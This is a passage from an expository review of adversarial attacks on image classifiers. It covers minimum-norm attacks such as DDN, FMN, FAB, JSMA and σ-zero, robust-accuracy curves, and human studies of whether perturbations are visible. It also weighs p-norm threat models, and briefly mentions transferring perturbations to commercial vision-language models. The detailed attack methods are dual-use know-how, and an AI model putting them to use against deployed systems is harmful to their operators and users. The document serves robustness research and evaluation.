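The attacker keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. Suppose the direction has settled, the boundary is 0.9 away and γ is 0.05. The budget ε starts at 1, falls to 0.95, 0.9025 and then 0.857, where the attack fails, and rises to 0.9002. One decrease and one increase together multiply ε by 0.9975, so alternating between them tests budgets near the boundary in finer steps than γ alone would allow.

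Rony and colleagues' DDN attack took under 10 minutes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DDN also found smaller perturbations in untargeted attacks.

Rescaling every perturbation to length ε works poorly for norms that favour sparse changes, because it restricts how the search can explore. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, therefore projected the perturbation onto the ball, as PGD does, which leaves it alone if it is already inside. Their attack, FMN, works for p = 0, 1, 2 and ∞. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the budget with the linear formula:

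ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + margin / ‖g‖_q

where g is the gradient of the logit margin. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance at the first step. After the first success, FMN shrinks ε when the model fails and enlarges it when the model recovers, by a percentage that declines over the run. Pintor and colleagues tested it on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models, allowing each rival attack at least 1,000 forward passes. FMN was faster and found smaller perturbations than earlier attacks for p = 0, 1 and ∞, and was about as good as the best for p = 2.

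In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) proposed FAB, the minimum-norm attack they later included in AutoAttack. FAB moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image, for p = 1, 2 or ∞. In the two-pixel example, it would move from (0.1, 0) towards (0.057, 0.037). According to Pintor and colleagues, FAB needs relatively few steps, but each requires solving a fairly compute-intensive optimisation problem. FAB cannot be made to produce a particular wrong class. Its targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the closest adversarial example, whatever class the model gives it.

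### Changing as few pixels as possible

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so an attacker who wants to minimise it must choose pixels one by one or replace the count with a smooth function.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, chooses pixels greedily. For each pair of pixels, it adds up the derivatives of the target logit to get α, and the derivatives of all the other logits to get β. It then changes the pair with the largest α × |β| among those with a positive α and a negative β. For example, a pair with α = 2 and β = −3 scores 6, so it is chosen over a pair with α = 4 and β = −1, which scores 4. The attack repeats these steps until the model gives the target answer or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

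This rule gives every logit equal importance. As Carlini and Wagner point out, JSMA rejects a change that raises the target logit by 10 if it also raises the logit of the least likely class by 15, although the second increase may have no effect on the answer. Searching all pairs also takes a lot of computation. For a 299 × 299-pixel ImageNet photograph, each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, or nearly 70 billion.

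Carlini and Wagner instead started with all the pixels and removed them one at a time. They ran their 2-norm attack, multiplied each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much it contributed, and fixed the pixel with the smallest estimate at its original value. They repeated this with the remaining pixels until the attack failed. For random target classes on MNIST, the attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. The method removes pixels greedily, so a smaller set may exist.

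*σ-zero* (2024) makes the count smooth enough for gradient descent by replacing it with

δ₁² / (δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ² / (δₙ² + σ)

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a value that has changed by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The slope is about a thousand times steeper at 0.01 than at 0.5, so descent pushes small changes to zero and hardly touches large ones. The attack alternates between two aims. It reduces the logit margin while the model is still right, and reduces the approximate count once the model is wrong.

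Attacks under the 1-norm also tend to concentrate on a few values, but they can often succeed without doing so. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to each value while keeping the total 1-norm budget. They ran FMN and two other attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. Caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original successes. For FMN on an ImageNet classifier, a cap of 8/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.7% to 88.8%. The attacker has to apply the cap during the search, because clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more. The effect of a cap varied more on networks trained to resist attack.

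### Robust accuracy at every budget

For each image, a minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest perturbation it finds that changes the answer. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which this size is greater than ε, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each value of ε.

Suppose five images have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.1 on model A, and 0.55 each on model B. Each square in the table represents one image that the model still classifies correctly.

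| ε | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ■■■■■ 100% | ■■■■■ 100% |
| 0.25 | ■■■■ 80% | ■■■■■ 100% |
| 0.5 | ■■■ 60% | ■■■■■ 100% |
| 0.65 | ■■ 40% | 0% |
| 0.9 | ■ 20% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% |

A test at ε = 0.5 would favour model B by 40 points, and a test at 0.65 would favour model A by the same amount. The area under each curve equals the average distance, which is 0.58 for A and 0.55 for B. The average ranks the models without requiring a choice of ε, but it doesn't show the budgets at which each model does better.

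Like any robust accuracy measured with an attack, the curve is only an upper limit.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Different attacks miss different examples, so taking the shortest distance found for each image lowers the curve. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, worked out how to divide a limited amount of computation among such attacks. Their pool contained seven methods, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD that adapts its perturbation budget as FMN does. They also included random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

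They tested 30 models trained to resist attack, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They used 17 of the models to choose the combinations of attacks and kept 13 for testing. Their algorithm started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack improved the curve most per unit of computation. They built combinations that used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately.

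For p = 0, σ-zero received 8,500 of the 12,000 passes. For p = 2, DDN and FMN received none, presumably because newer methods in the pool had already found equally close examples.

Scionis and colleagues compared these combinations with AutoAttack. To give AutoAttack a curve, they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points. They scored each curve by how close it came to the best curve the whole pool could produce. The table shows the results for the 13 test models with 12,000 passes.

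| Norm | Models where the combination's curve was at least as good as AutoAttack's | Models where it was at least as good at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| p = 2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| p = ∞ | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The gain was largest for p = 2, where accuracy on one ImageNet model fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. For p = ∞, the most common setting, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the standard budget. AutoAttack combines four attacks, so these figures do not measure the gain over a single attack. AutoAttack also needed less computation at a single budget, using between about 200 and 7,000 passes on the test models. Increasing the combinations' computation from 4,000 to 12,000 passes brought their curves only 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points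 closer to the pool's best on average.

The full curves show how much a ranking can depend on ε. Under the 2-norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the range of budgets. Under the ∞-norm, however, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order at a budget above the standard one. Rankings also depended heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under the ∞-norm was 16th under the 2-norm and 14th under the 1-norm.

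Extra computation can only lower a measured curve, so a tester can sometimes reject a model early. One CIFAR-10 model's curve after 4,000 passes lay entirely below another's after 12,000, so further attacks on the weaker model could not have reversed the order. But every attack in the pool relies on gradients. If a defence makes those gradients useless, the measured distances may be large even when adversarial examples exist close to the original images.

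## What people can see at the usual budgets

Researchers have to show people the images to learn whether they notice a perturbation at the usual budgets, and the result depends on the question asked. "Imperceptible" has three meanings in this literature, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning | Claim about the viewer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | Someone looking for a change cannot find it | Ask which images are altered |
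| Inconspicuous | Someone with no reason to look does not become suspicious | Give viewers another task and see whether they raise doubts |
| Label-preserving | Someone still names the object in the original image | Ask what the image shows |

A change that nobody can detect is also inconspicuous and preserves the label. A detectable change may have only one of these properties. Coloured grain added to a photograph of a horse leaves the horse recognisable, but a viewer may wonder what happened to the photograph. Turning the horse into a convincing dog arouses no suspicion, but makes the original label wrong.

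Whether a perturbation must be inconspicuous or only preserve the label depends on the threat model. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the example of someone wearing a disguise to mislead an airport surveillance system, who has to be inconspicuous because security officers might notice the disguise. A benchmark of robust accuracy needs perturbations that preserve the label, because it counts any answer other than the original label as a mistake. The budgets on the *RobustBench* leaderboard assume only that perturbations preserve the label.

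### Can people detect the change?

Three recent studies asked people to find altered images. The largest, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), surveyed 330 people recruited through the website Prolific. The images were photographs of birds at 224 × 224 pixels. Participants first saw two example pairs, each with an unaltered photograph and a perturbed one. The perturbation was 8/255 in the first pair and 1/255 in the second, to show them how faint a change could be. They then judged 50 images, consisting of ten photographs in five versions each: unaltered, and perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255.

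*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) presents perturbations that stop an image generator from learning a person's face from a few photographs. They are useful only if the owner can still share the photographs. For each of three budgets, 26 volunteers looked at 30 pairs of face photographs, each an original next to its perturbed version. They could answer that the first image was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same.

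Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked commercial vision-language models with perturbations computed from gradients on public models. Ten groups of users each judged 50 images in random order, 25 perturbed and 25 clean. The table gives the share of perturbed images that people identified in each study.

| Images | Viewing | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
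|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | One at a time | Over 50% | Over 80% | – |
| Faces | In pairs | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Assorted photographs | One at a time | – | 27.4% | 42% |

Participants in the bird survey nearly always missed the change at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. Xu and colleagues used 4/255 in their main experiments because larger budgets tend to add visible noise.

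### Flags on clean images

These rates can't be compared directly, because a detection rate means little without the rate at which people flag clean images. In the bird survey, 40 of the 50 images were perturbed, so a participant who answered "perturbed" every time would have detected every attack and been right about 80% of the images. Redgrave and Czajka chart how often people flagged clean images but give no number.

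Their survey is still good evidence that larger budgets are easier to see, because participants flagged 8/255 far more often than 1/255. If they had ignored the images, they would have flagged all budgets equally often. The survey is weaker evidence for the 80% figure, because participants had just seen examples of the noise. They also saw every photograph in five versions, so they may have spotted some changes by remembering a cleaner copy.

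Zhao and colleagues report both rates. At 16/255, users flagged 42% of the perturbed images and 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%. Fainter changes therefore led to more false alarms as well as fewer detections. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of perturbed images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

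Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2%) is −2.05. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. Zhao and colleagues' rates give a d′ of about 1.85 at 16/255 and 0.88 at 8/255. Under the theory's usual assumptions, people with the same ability to tell the images apart who were equally willing to give either answer would have judged about 82% of the images correctly at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255.

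The low detection rates therefore come partly from the users' caution. Zhao and colleagues write that 58% of their images at 16/255 pass the human check, but the users were also very reluctant to call any image perturbed. These d′ values are only approximate because the rates are averaged over groups.

Every pair in the face study contained a perturbed image, so the study could not measure false alarms. Xu and colleagues treat the 35% at 4/255 as chance, since there were three possible answers. This is doubtful, because a volunteer who saw no difference had good reason to answer "both the same", which was always wrong. The volunteers could have scored 35% by seeing nothing and picking evenly among the three answers, or by seeing about a third of the differences and answering "both the same" for the rest. Telling these apart would require knowing how often they gave each wrong answer.

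This ambiguity matters less at 8/255. Volunteers scored 60.8%, but would have scored 50% if they had seen nothing and always guessed between the first and second image. All three studies suggest that people who look for a change of 8/255 can detect it some of the time. The evidence for 4/255 is mixed. McNeal and Ratan Murty's supposedly unnoticeable 2-norm budget, at 3.3 levels per value, is close to the point where detection passed 50% in the bird survey.

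### Would anyone become suspicious?

None of these studies tested whether the changes are inconspicuous, because all of them told people to look for altered images. Redgrave and Czajka nevertheless argue that even untrained operators of real systems could usually identify the cause of a failure at 8/255, so small perturbations are the greater danger. But their participants knew that some images were perturbed and had seen what the perturbations looked like. An operator with another job to do would probably notice fewer perturbed images.

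Adversarial images would also be rarer in practice than in a survey. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 images if one in 1,000 were adversarial and an operator flagged images at the rates Zhao and colleagues measured.

| Budget | Adversarial images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42 of 100 | 1,998 of 99,900 | 2.1% |
| 8/255 | 27 of 100 | 6,893 of 99,900 | 0.4% |

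At 8/255, about 250 of every 251 flags would be false alarms. So even if people can detect a change in an experiment, that ability can give them little protection in practice. An operator who checks only the images behind surprising decisions would do better, because a larger share of those images would be adversarial.

### Do people still give the original label?

Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still give perturbed images their original labels. They asked 399 people to label 25 images each, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial examples that fooled Mądry and colleagues' robust networks but were not designed to mislead people. A third saw images within a similar distance of the originals that Sharif and colleagues had built to mislead both people and the network. Each group saw only one kind of image, so nobody could compare a perturbed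 image with its original.

For the CIFAR-10 images, they used SSIM, a formula for how alike two images look, to control similarity to the original. Under the ∞-norm, they ran PGD and adjusted the image after every step to raise SSIM for the second group and lower it for the third. Under the 2-norm, they started the search from an image with high or low SSIM at the chosen distance. For the digits in the third group, a team member edited the images by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's answers. The table gives the share of labels that matched the original class.

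| Limit | Dataset | Unaltered | Attack on the network | Attack on network and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–5% of pixels changed | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ∞-norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in a digit image was enough to make people mistake one digit for another, and they were confident in their wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, people's confidence fell along with their accuracy.

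A small p-norm does not guarantee that people will still give an image its original label. But both limits in Sharif and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment are far larger than those normally used. The ∞-norm limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the 2-norm limit of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 themselves because they found no published upper limit. They also stress that their experiment shows what can happen within the norm limits, and that the adversarial examples in earlier papers could still be imperceptible. Under the ∞-norm, the ordinary attack lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%. The drop from 93% to 89% under the 2-norm was not statistically significant.

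### Invalid images at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for the usual CIFAR-10 budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model of its time, which was 73.71% accurate against AutoAttack at 8/255. The model failed on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Its accuracy on normal images was 93.68%, so about 630 of these failures were not due to the attack.

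Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. They gave the right class for about 64% of the attacked images on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 was right on 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label every image that the model got right:

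(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

This is close to the limit that their scaling laws predict for models with unlimited training. The agreement is suggestive, but models may not share people's limit, because they may use traces of the original class that people cannot see.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image invalid if it no longer visibly showed its labelled class. To guard against lucky guesses, they counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, 28% of those that fooled the model and 7% of the test set.

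Bartoldson and colleagues divided the invalid images into two kinds. They call 39% of them deceptive, because the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One test image of a horse looked like a dog after the attack, and others had gained features of birds or deer. They call the remaining images ambiguous, because no object was clear. Even the weaker 10-step attack used in training made the horse look like something between a horse and a dog.

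Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark so that the score measures how close a model is to human performance. It would be hard to do this once for all models, because an attack builds new images for each model, and an image that becomes invalid in an attack on one model may stay valid in an attack on another.

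### How far to trust three labellers

The panel had only three people, so one unusual labeller could move the average considerably. All three worked in the research group, knew the purpose of the test and knew that the images were perturbed. They were also familiar with CIFAR-10, which probably helped them. Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small-scale and published some of the images as an online quiz so that others could add to the results.

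The 90% estimate has errors in both directions. It is too high if people would mislabel some of the 7,371 images that nobody checked. They probably would, since Sharif and colleagues' participants correctly labeled only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although those participants may have been less careful or less familiar with the classes.

The estimate also overstates the attack's damage, because some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even before the attack. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, the attack reduced each person's correct answers by about 660, or 6.6% of the test set. The remaining errors, about 3% of the test set, were on images that the person would have mislabelled anyway. The rule for invalid images has the same weakness, since it applies whether or not the labellers recognised the original. The three people also labelled the originals after seeing the attacked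 versions, which may have made the originals easier to recognise and inflated the drop.

These problems affect the exact figures more than the main finding. All three people did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, and many of their wrong answers matched the model's. An attack on a robust model at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can therefore change what people see, and the assumption that the true class stays the same within the budget fails for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test the usual ImageNet budget, so the share of invalid images there remains unknown.

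### SSIM and LPIPS

Because human studies are slow and expensive, many papers report a computed measure of similarity instead. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For windows a and b with mean brightness μ, standard deviation σ and covariance σₐᵦ, it is

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / ((μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂))

With pixels between 0 and 1, the constants are usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Identical images score 1. The main difference between SSIM and a p-norm is that the same noise lowers the SSIM score more in a flat region than in a textured one. Suppose an attacker moves every value in a window up or down by the full budget, in a pattern unrelated to the picture and with no change in average brightness. The table compares a perfectly flat window with one whose values have a standard deviation of 0.1.

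| Window | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Textured | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

People easily notice faint grain on a clear sky or smooth skin but have trouble finding it among leaves or feathers. A single SSIM score for a whole photograph can hide this difference, because a large textured area raises the average even if the noise in a small flat area is obvious.

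Xu and colleagues, whose standard budget was 4/255, report an SSIM of 0.986 for their protected faces. They also report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure based on the mean squared change, of 59.95 decibels. That would mean a typical change of only a quarter of a level per value, whereas changing every value by the full 4 levels would give about 36 decibels. By the formula above, a quarter-level change should give an SSIM above 0.99 on ordinary photographs, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. A high score alone is also weak evidence of what the volunteers saw.

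SSIM is also a poor test of label preservation. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph and got an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original. Shifting and rotating a picture of a horse lowered SSIM to 0.36, although anyone could still see the horse. SSIM still gives some information about whether people will label an image correctly. In their labelling experiment, at the same 2-norm of 6, people were right on 89% of the images that started from a high SSIM and on 57% of those that started from a low one.

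Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a neural network trained to classify images and measures the distance between their activations at several layers. It weights these distances to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A score of 0 means the activations are identical, and higher scores mean the images are less similar.

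LPIPS, which compares images by the distance between their network features, can track human judgement of ordinary distortions such as blur better than pixel differences do. Adversarial examples are harder to measure this way because they exploit the large changes in a network's activations that small changes to a picture can cause. Sharif and colleagues note that Goodfellow and colleagues found this disappointing, because computer vision researchers often used distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance. An attacker can also include LPIPS in the loss and search for images that score well on it. LPIPS and SSIM can help compare similar attacks, but neither has a threshold at which people reliably see no difference.

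### Why the results differ

At 16/255, people detected 88.3% of the perturbed faces but only 42% of Zhao and colleagues' images. Much of this gap may come from how the images were shown. Viewers who see two versions side by side can compare their grain, while viewers who see a single image have to decide whether its grain comes from an attack, the camera or file compression. Side-by-side viewing is the stricter test of whether a change is undetectable, but single viewing is closer to most real attacks because the victim rarely has the original.

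The type of picture probably matters too. Faces have large areas of smooth skin, where noise is easier to see. But the bird survey, which also used single viewing, found far higher rates at 8/255 than Zhao and colleagues did, even though feathers and leaves should hide noise well. Its participants may have answered "perturbed" more readily because most of their images were perturbed.

A perturbation's pattern also affects how visible it is. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told the participants that half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed, so the results rank the attacks but don't give detection rates. The sizes in the table are converted to levels from Zhao and colleagues' 2-norm figures, which were evidently averaged per value.

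| Attack | Typical change per value | Share of images picked |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 levels | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 levels | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 levels | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 levels | 30% |

The two attacks that used less of the budget were harder to spot. SSA-CWA made slightly larger changes than AnyAttack, but people picked its images much less often. With only ten participants, the small gap between the last two attacks is not meaningful, but the 30-point gap between SSA-CWA and AnyAttack suggests that a perturbation's appearance matters as well as its size.

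Resolution affects detection and labelling differently. On a 224 × 224 photograph, changes to single pixels form a fine grain that leaves the object's outline intact. On a 32 × 32 image, a few pixels may make up an animal's whole head, so the same change per pixel can alter its shape. This may help explain why so many CIFAR-10 images became invalid at 8/255. However, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues showed that perturbations with a small 2-norm can also mislead people on high-resolution ImageNet photographs.

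Viewing time matters most when the attacked network has not been trained to resist attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that in a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, images made with such networks misled people only when they had limited time to look. Sharif and colleagues add that the perturbations in that study were larger than usual. Images made with robust networks, which have been trained to resist attack, can mislead people even when they have extra time. Gaziv and colleagues found that people were more easily fooled when the attacked network was robust.

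A likely reason is that a robust network relies less on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. An attacker can fool an ordinary network by changing patterns that people ignore, so the result looks like the original with faint noise. A robust network responds more to shapes and textures that people also use, so the attacker has to change those. A budget of 8/255 that leaves the original label correct in an attack on an ordinary model can therefore make it wrong in an attack on a robust one. As models become more robust, invalid images may make up a growing share of the failures that benchmarks count against them.

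## Whether a p-norm is the right limit on the attacker

The reasoning behind a p-norm limit is that a perturbation with a small norm leaves the image looking the same, so the correct label stays the same too. A model that changes its answer has therefore made a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this is convenient because researchers can apply a test image's known label to every image within the limit, and so test a model on images that nobody has labelled.

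We can fairly safely infer that two images that look identical have the same correct label, because people have no reason to label them differently. This holds for a single change but not for a long series of them. A hundred changes, each too small to see, can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and the correct label changes at some point in the series. The inference that two images look identical because their difference has a small p-norm is much weaker.

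### A large norm with the same appearance

Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour image is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge one pixel to the left turns 32 pixels from black to white, which few people would notice. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change from 0 to 1. The change has an ∞-norm of 1, a 1-norm of 96 and a 2-norm of √96, or about 9.8, which is nearly 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

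Slightly rotating and shifting a real photograph can also produce a perturbation with a large p-norm. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had altered in this way, causing a network to misclassify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both images, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the perturbation had a 2-norm of at least 15.83 and an ∞-norm of at least 0.87. Defences designed for perturbations with small p-norms failed against such changes.

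Raising ε until the ball includes these images doesn't help, because the ball would then also include the uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues warned about. The values in a typical CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the grey image is only about 14 away from it in 2-norm, closer than the shifted horse is to its original.

### A small norm with a different label

The opposite failure occurs when a change within the budget alters the image's true class. In the labelling studies described above, people misread digits after changes to about 35 pixels. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied how robust models classify such images. They looked for what they call invariance adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the model's answer stays the same. Ordinary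 adversarial examples instead exploit a model's excessive sensitivity, changing its answer without changing the true class.

They used MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which models had become strongly robust. For each test digit, they slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes and picked the one closest to the test digit. They then changed the test digit to match that image as closely as the budget allowed. When the budget limited the number of changed pixels, they also dropped groups of changes that the new digit did not need. The search used no model, so the same images could test every model.

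Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table cover only images that people had relabelled, and show how often each network gave the new label. Mądry and colleagues trained the defended network against PGD with an ε of 0.3, so only the middle row is within its training limit.

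| Change | Attacks that changed people's label | Undefended network agrees with people | Defended network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ∞-norm of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ∞-norm of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The middle row is based on only about 20 images, but the defended network did worse in all three rows. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against PGD with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people on these images. A training budget of 0.2 was enough to make a network do worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 and above.

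A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't protect a network against perturbations that stay within the limit but change the label people give the image. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network by Zhang and colleagues with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for any perturbation with an ∞-norm of up to 0.4. On 100 images generated automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but people had switched labels on 37% of the images, and the network agreed with them on only 63%. One of the researchers then made 50 more images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. People changed their label on 88% of the hand-made images at 0.4, and the network agreed with them on 12%. A network that never changes its answer would be expected to have the same rates of agreement. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong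 for many of these images.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can ignore such changes and still do well on normal digits because of how MNIST was prepared. Every digit is centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so a crude feature like the number of bright pixels helps to pick out the 8s, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can hardly alter it. This feature has little to do with what makes a digit an 8, so a network that relies on it resists the attacker but may keep the same label when the digit has really changed. Rotating and shifting the training digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

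The results on MNIST concern large budgets, and Tramèr and colleagues could only give examples for photographs. In one, a perturbation with a 2-norm of 19, far above the usual budgets, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm was barely visible. However, the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 show that the problem also occurs at a customary budget on CIFAR-10. When a perturbation really changes what an image shows, a benchmark that keeps the original label counts a model as correct only if it ignores the change.

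### Does a real attacker need to go unnoticed?

Even a norm that matched human vision perfectly would be a poor limit if attackers did not care whether people noticed their changes. Gilmer and colleagues made this objection in 2018. They examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random test image and may change it only within a p-norm ball. They then looked for real systems where such a limit would make sense, and sorted attackers by what restricts them.

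| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Deliver a payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

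People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to limit the change to a few intensity levels per pixel. A spammer can build an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. In several cases a less visible change would help the attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make the change invisible can use a visible one.

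Papers on defences often give the example of an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind can also blow signs down, so the car's designers need a safeguard against missed signs even if nobody attacks.

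They also describe an attack with no perturbation, in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on normal images. The robust CIFAR-10 network that Sharif and colleagues attacked was 87.3% accurate on the test set, so it misclassified about one unaltered image in eight. An undefended network with 94.37% accuracy misclassifies about one in eighteen.

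Ian Goodfellow, who helped write the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the overall number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method picks a single point near each image. These points take up no volume in the space of images, yet an undefended model is wrong on most of them. He proposed weighing accuracy on normal images against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one such comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

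Protective perturbations for face photographs, which Xu and colleagues tested, are a more recent use that is closer to the invisible attack. The owner of the photographs needs them to look good but doesn't need the change to be undetectable, so this case also fits the second row of the table better than the first.

### Failure under small changes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that the p-norm attacker is unrealistic but defend its use in tests. They argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones. For example, a video pirate who can crop a video can also add faint noise to it, and so can use any attack that works within the p-norm ball.

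The argument holds only if realistic attackers can do everything the p-norm attacker can, and some cannot. A malware author must keep the program working, which rules out many small changes to its features. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign cannot set each pixel that a camera records, and someone without the model's weights cannot compute its gradient. The argument also holds only if every image in the ball has the same correct label as the original. If a change within the ball turns a 3 into a 5, the model is right to change its answer.

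The larger gap, as Carlini and colleagues note, is that the argument gives no reason to trust a model that passes, only a reason to distrust one that fails. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its ∞-norm limit at the time. They let the attacker change background pixels by any amount, but only those more than two steps away from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. An attacker without access to the weights could also fool the network by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

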